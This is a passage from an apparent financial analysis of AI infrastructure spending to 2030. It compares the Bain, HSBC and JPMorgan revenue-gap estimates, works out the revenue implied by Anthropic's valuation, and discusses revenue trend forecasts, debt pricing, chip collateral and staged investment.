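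At Epoch AI's 2026 costs, 200 gigawatts would cost $2.2 trillion a year if everything lasts five years and $1.4 trillion if it lasts ten. The difference is almost as large as Bain's shortfall. Bain also expected about $500 billion of capital spending. If that is a yearly figure, it would pay for only about 13 gigawatts a year at Epoch AI's full price, far too few to reach 200 by 2030. Bain may therefore have counted only the buildings and their power equipment.

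Fortune (2025) reported that HSBC, which analyzed only OpenAI, expected the company to spend $792 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030. HSBC forecast that OpenAI's revenue would grow to more than $213 billion in 2030, but still estimated a $207 billion funding shortfall. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's own revenue projection was slightly lower, at about $200 billion, so unusual pessimism about sales doesn't explain the shortfall.

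The gap HSBC estimates depends heavily on how many people pay for ChatGPT. Fudzilla reports that raising the paying share of users to 20% would add $194 billion of revenue by 2030, nearly enough to close the gap, while another 500 million users would add only about $36 billion. Bisnow quotes HSBC as saying it didn't know how far OpenAI could cut its commitments if demand disappointed.

HSBC's cost estimate has held up well, since OpenAI's July plan of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 is only 8% higher. HSBC's revenue estimate may be too low, because OpenAI hopes for $105 billion in revenue in 2027 and would then reach HSBC's 2030 figure by growing 27% a year.

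| Estimate | What it covers | Original result | With 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI investment worldwide through 2030 | $650 billion of revenue a year | About $700 billion a year |
| Bain | 200 gigawatts of new computing by 2030 | $2 trillion of revenue a year | $1.4 trillion to $2.2 trillion a year |
| HSBC | OpenAI's finances to 2030 | $207 billion to raise | $278 billion of cash burn, on OpenAI's own projection |

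HSBC's figure is the total OpenAI must raise over several years, so it isn't comparable with the other two, which are yearly. It also isn't quite the same as cash burn, because OpenAI can cover some of its losses with money it already has.

Goldman Sachs bases its estimate of AI capital spending on Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, then adds the cost of the buildings and power that so many chips would need. Its baseline is $765 billion in 2026, growing to $1.6 trillion a year. Goldman says it is not forecasting how much AI people will use. The baseline is useful to a supplier of electrical transformers, but it can't show whether the Nvidia forecasts are sensible, because it assumes them.

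### What Anthropic's share price requires

Share investors can run the same calculation backwards. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a June note for the data company PitchBook, asked what Anthropic would have to earn to be worth the $965 billion at which it had just raised money. The usual formula is:

> value today = free cash flow in 2030 ÷ (r − g) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Rolfes set r, the yearly return that shareholders require, at 12%, and g, the growth rate after 2030, at 3%. With t, the number of years until 2030, between three and four, Anthropic needs free cash flow of about $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. Rolfes assumed Anthropic could keep 30% to 35% of revenue as free cash flow, so it needs revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion that year.

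Investors in Anthropic's November IPO valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all stock options and restricted shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). In proportion, that valuation requires $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030, or a little less because 2030 is now nearer. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, so revenue would have to grow about 60% a year for four years to reach the bottom of the range.

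Small changes in the inputs change the valuation a lot. If shareholders required a 10% annual return instead of 12%, the same cash flow in 2030 would be worth 38% more today. Rolfes's scenarios ranged from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion, with a base case of $550 billion to $875 billion. Five months later, investors invested at a valuation nearly double the top of the base case.

Rolfes's test was whether Anthropic could keep 40% to 50% of its revenue after paying for all its compute. Rolfes expected the third quarter to show whether the 44% projected for the second was a fluke. The actual margin was about 52% in the second quarter and fell to about 42% in the third, as Rolfes had feared it might, but that was still within the range. Rolfes was too cautious about sales, forecasting revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion for 2026. Anthropic had already earned about $33 billion by the end of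 September.

### Extending the trend

In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that Anthropic's annualised revenue would catch up with OpenAI's in August 2026, at about $43 billion (90% interval February 2026 to April 2027). It fitted a constant yearly growth rate to each company's revenue, starting when the company first reported $1 billion. Anthropic's revenue had been multiplying by about 10 a year (90% confidence interval 8 to 12) and OpenAI's by about 3.4.

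Anthropic's revenue run-rate passed OpenAI's about four months early. Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* reports that this happened at $30 billion, a level that Rolfes says Anthropic reached in April. Anthropic's reported quarterly revenue was still lower in the first quarter, at $4.7 billion against OpenAI's $5.7 billion, but was well ahead in the second.

The forecast was much further off for Anthropic than for OpenAI, although the error in timing looks modest. The trend put OpenAI's revenue at $43 billion in August, and You and Bye report that it was over $40 billion. The table compares Anthropic's reported revenue with the tenfold trend, assuming the predicted crossing was in mid-August.

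| 2026 | Anthropic on Epoch AI's trend | Anthropic as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | $19 billion | $30 billion |
| End of May | $27 billion | $47 billion |
| End of July | $39 billion | $65 billion |
| End of October | $70 billion | $81 billion |

At the end of May, Anthropic was about 75% above a forecast trend that many people thought reckless. By the end of October it was only 16% above. Someone who checked only then would find the forecast fairly good and miss the burst of growth and the slowdown that followed.

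The more cautious forecasts did worse. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's growth seemed to have slowed to about sevenfold a year since July 2025. A statistical comparison moderately supported a model with that slowdown, in which Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in December. Both companies expected slower growth in 2026 than Epoch AI's trends implied, about 2.2-fold at OpenAI and fourfold or less at Anthropic. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter predicted that Anthropic would grow threefold to fivefold and was unlikely to draw level by the end of the year, but it had grown ninefold by October.

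The companies count revenue differently, which could change the date when Anthropic passed OpenAI. When customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic records the full price, whereas OpenAI records only what it receives from its cloud partner. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three companies. If they kept 20% of those sales, Anthropic's $30 billion in April would be about $27 billion on OpenAI's method, only slightly ahead of OpenAI, and a larger cut would move the date back by some weeks. Anthropic would still lead in the second quarter, because the cloud companies would have had to keep nearly 90% of the sales they handled to bring its $11.6 billion down to OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

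Epoch AI warned that its interval reflected only noise in the data, not an overall judgement of what would happen. The choice of companies is another source of error. Both companies were on the chart because they had passed $1 billion and kept growing, while You and Bye note that other dedicated model developers had been below that level. A lender who judged a new developer by the growth of these two would be relying only on companies that had succeeded.

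A fitted line also can't explain why revenue grows. You and Bye consider two possible causes. If customers are only catching up with what models can already do, growth will fade as the market fills. If each improvement in the models opens up new work, growth can continue as long as the models keep improving. They also show that naively extending a tripling every year would bring AI revenue to the present size of the world economy in about six years.

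Analysts have little data from which to forecast revenue for multi-component products. Poetiq and AMI Labs have no long revenue history, and a leaderboard score can lose its commercial value in a week.

### What the price of debt reveals

Lenders seldom publish their opinion of a borrower, but they charge for it. A rough rule links the two:

> extra interest ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost

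On Anthropic's first chip deal, lenders without Broadcom's guarantee charge 2.75 percentage points more interest than those with it. If they would lose the whole loan in a default, the extra interest covers a 2.75% chance of default each year, or 13% over the five-year lease. If they expect to recover 40% of the loan, it covers a 4.6% chance each year, or 21% over the lease.

These figures probably overstate what lenders expect, because the unguaranteed loans are also repaid last and may be hard to sell. On the other hand, the rate on the guaranteed loans already includes some allowance for trouble at Broadcom.

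thezvi reports a rating of BB+ on Anthropic's bonds, one notch below investment grade, and thought a yield of about 8.5% on its junior debt fair compared with other bonds. In that case, the same post argues, the shares were a far better purchase. A lender receives 8.5% whether Anthropic doubles in size or grows twentyfold, so debt prices contain almost no information about the upside that attracts shareholders to scaling.

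Debt prices are a useful warning because they respond quickly when investors' mood changes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management reported in August that investors were charging technology companies more than the average investment-grade borrower, after years of charging them less. The five big cloud companies had sold $194 billion of bonds in six months, compared with $17 billion in all of 2024. Investors had typically offered 3.5 to 4.5 times the money the companies wanted, but the first surprise sale in the second half of the year drew only 1.4 times. The firm expected "indigestion" rather than a crisis. By November, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) described a concern that there might not be enough capital for everyone's plans.

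Chip lifetimes matter to lenders because the chips are the collateral. According to Estrada, JPMorgan found that loans covered more than 85% of project costs on average and more than 90% in some cases. Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with an $85 million loan at 6%, repaid in five equal yearly instalments. After one year it owes $70 million. If the chips have lost 28% of their value, they are worth $72 million, just enough to cover the debt. If they have lost 40%, they are worth $60 million, which is $10 million less than the debt. In Lauricella's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes called using chips as collateral "just crazy", but added that they do keep earning revenue.

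The interest rate on one loan also doesn't measure how many loans would default together. If a lender has five loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the defaults are independent, the chance that three or more default is about 0.9%. If all five borrowers depend on the same demand for AI and default together, that chance is 10%. The average loss is the same in both cases, and the interest rate on each loan might be too, but the second set of loans could bankrupt the lender.

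AI borrowers look more like the second set. Debt tied to AI made up about 15% of the corporate bond market in late May, according to the Miami Herald. J.P. Morgan Asset Management says the main American corporate bond index leaves out a growing share of data-centre financing, so investors who rely on that index to track their exposure will underestimate how much they have. Anthropic told investors that its suppliers also depend on outside credit, and that if credit became scarce, capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", Khaleej Times reported. A credit squeeze could therefore hurt Anthropic even if all its customers kept paying.

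Credit pricing says little about an orchestration start-up, which has no racks to seize and whose customers can leave. Such companies usually sell shares.

### Paying in stages

An example with invented numbers shows the value of a small first payment. Bet A resembles a large training run or data centre. It costs $10 billion upfront and has a 60% chance of bringing in $25 billion and a 40% chance of bringing in only $3 billion. Bet B resembles a new modular architecture. It starts with $0.5 billion of research that has a 15% chance of success. The investor spends another $10 billion only if the research succeeds, and then earns $60 billion.

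> expected gain from A = 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 3 − 10 = $6.2 billion
>
> expected gain from B = 0.15 × (60 − 10) − 0.5 = $7.0 billion

The averages are close, but Bet B loses money far more often and loses far less each time. It loses $0.5 billion in 85% of cases, while Bet A loses $7 billion in 40% of cases.

Nearly all of Bet B's value comes from the investor's option to stop if the research fails. If the investor had to commit the whole $10.5 billion at the start, Bet B would lose $1.5 billion on average. The option to withhold the second payment is worth $8.5 billion. AMI Labs' investors bought something like the first stage of Bet B.

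However, small changes in the assumptions reverse this ranking. Bet B falls behind Bet A if its chance of success is 13% instead of 15%, and nobody can estimate the odds of an unproven design that precisely. It also falls behind if better general models reduce its eventual earnings from $60 billion to $54 billion while the research is under way.

Scaling can also proceed in stages. Suppose the investor in Bet A could first spend $2 billion on trial runs that showed for certain whether the project would succeed. In the 40% of cases where it would fail, the investor would stop and lose only the $2 billion. Otherwise the investor would spend the remaining $8 billion and receive $25 billion. The expected gain would be $8.2 billion, more than Bet B's. Real trial runs predict a model's error well but its revenue badly, so the investor would get only part of that improvement. Lenders who release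 money as racks arrive, and developers who open a campus one building at a time, have a more limited version of the same option to stop.

Contracts can also include exit rights, whose value doesn't appear in a required-revenue figure. Rolfes estimated in June that leaving SpaceX's data centres would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity and engineering work, or about two and a half to four months of rent at the time. SpaceX can also end the contract, which could hurt Anthropic most during a shortage, when another customer might pay more.

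Correlation matters for research bets too. Ten independent copies of Bet B would cost $5 billion and have an 80% chance of producing at least one success. If all ten relied on the same idea about world models, they might succeed or fail together, and that chance could be as low as 15%. An investor who backs several laboratories founded on similar ideas may therefore have less protection than one who backs the same number founded on unrelated ideas.

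### Who publishes the estimates

Many of the people who publish these estimates earn money from the industry. In June, JPMorgan called the AI spending boom increasingly profitable, and Rolfes reported that the bank was in early talks to help sell Anthropic's shares. Goldman Sachs, which publishes the baseline built on Nvidia's expected sales, was one of the two lead underwriters of that share sale. Bain advises companies on technology. J.P. Morgan Asset Management ended its August article on AI debt by recommending active management, which it sells.

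Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the share sale, told Khaleej Times that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". He may be right, but his firm also has a financial interest in this view because its stake would be worth most if the view were correct.

These interests don't all favour the same conclusion. JPMorgan's $650 billion figure came with a warning about the telecoms boom, when companies laid fibre-optic cable but "the revenue curve failed to materialize at a pace that justified continued investment". Bain's shortfall is alarming, but alarm among executives may bring a consultancy more business.

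Analysts' past errors are a better guide to their forecasts than their motives are. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected the big cloud companies to spend $533 billion in 2026, and in June JPMorgan's research arm expected $650 billion. The five largest are now on course to spend $780 billion to $810 billion. Underestimating this spending made scaling look better, because every extra dollar spent raises the revenue that the industry must eventually earn. Analysts also underestimated Anthropic's revenue, which made scaling look worse than it turned out to be, at least for Anthropic.
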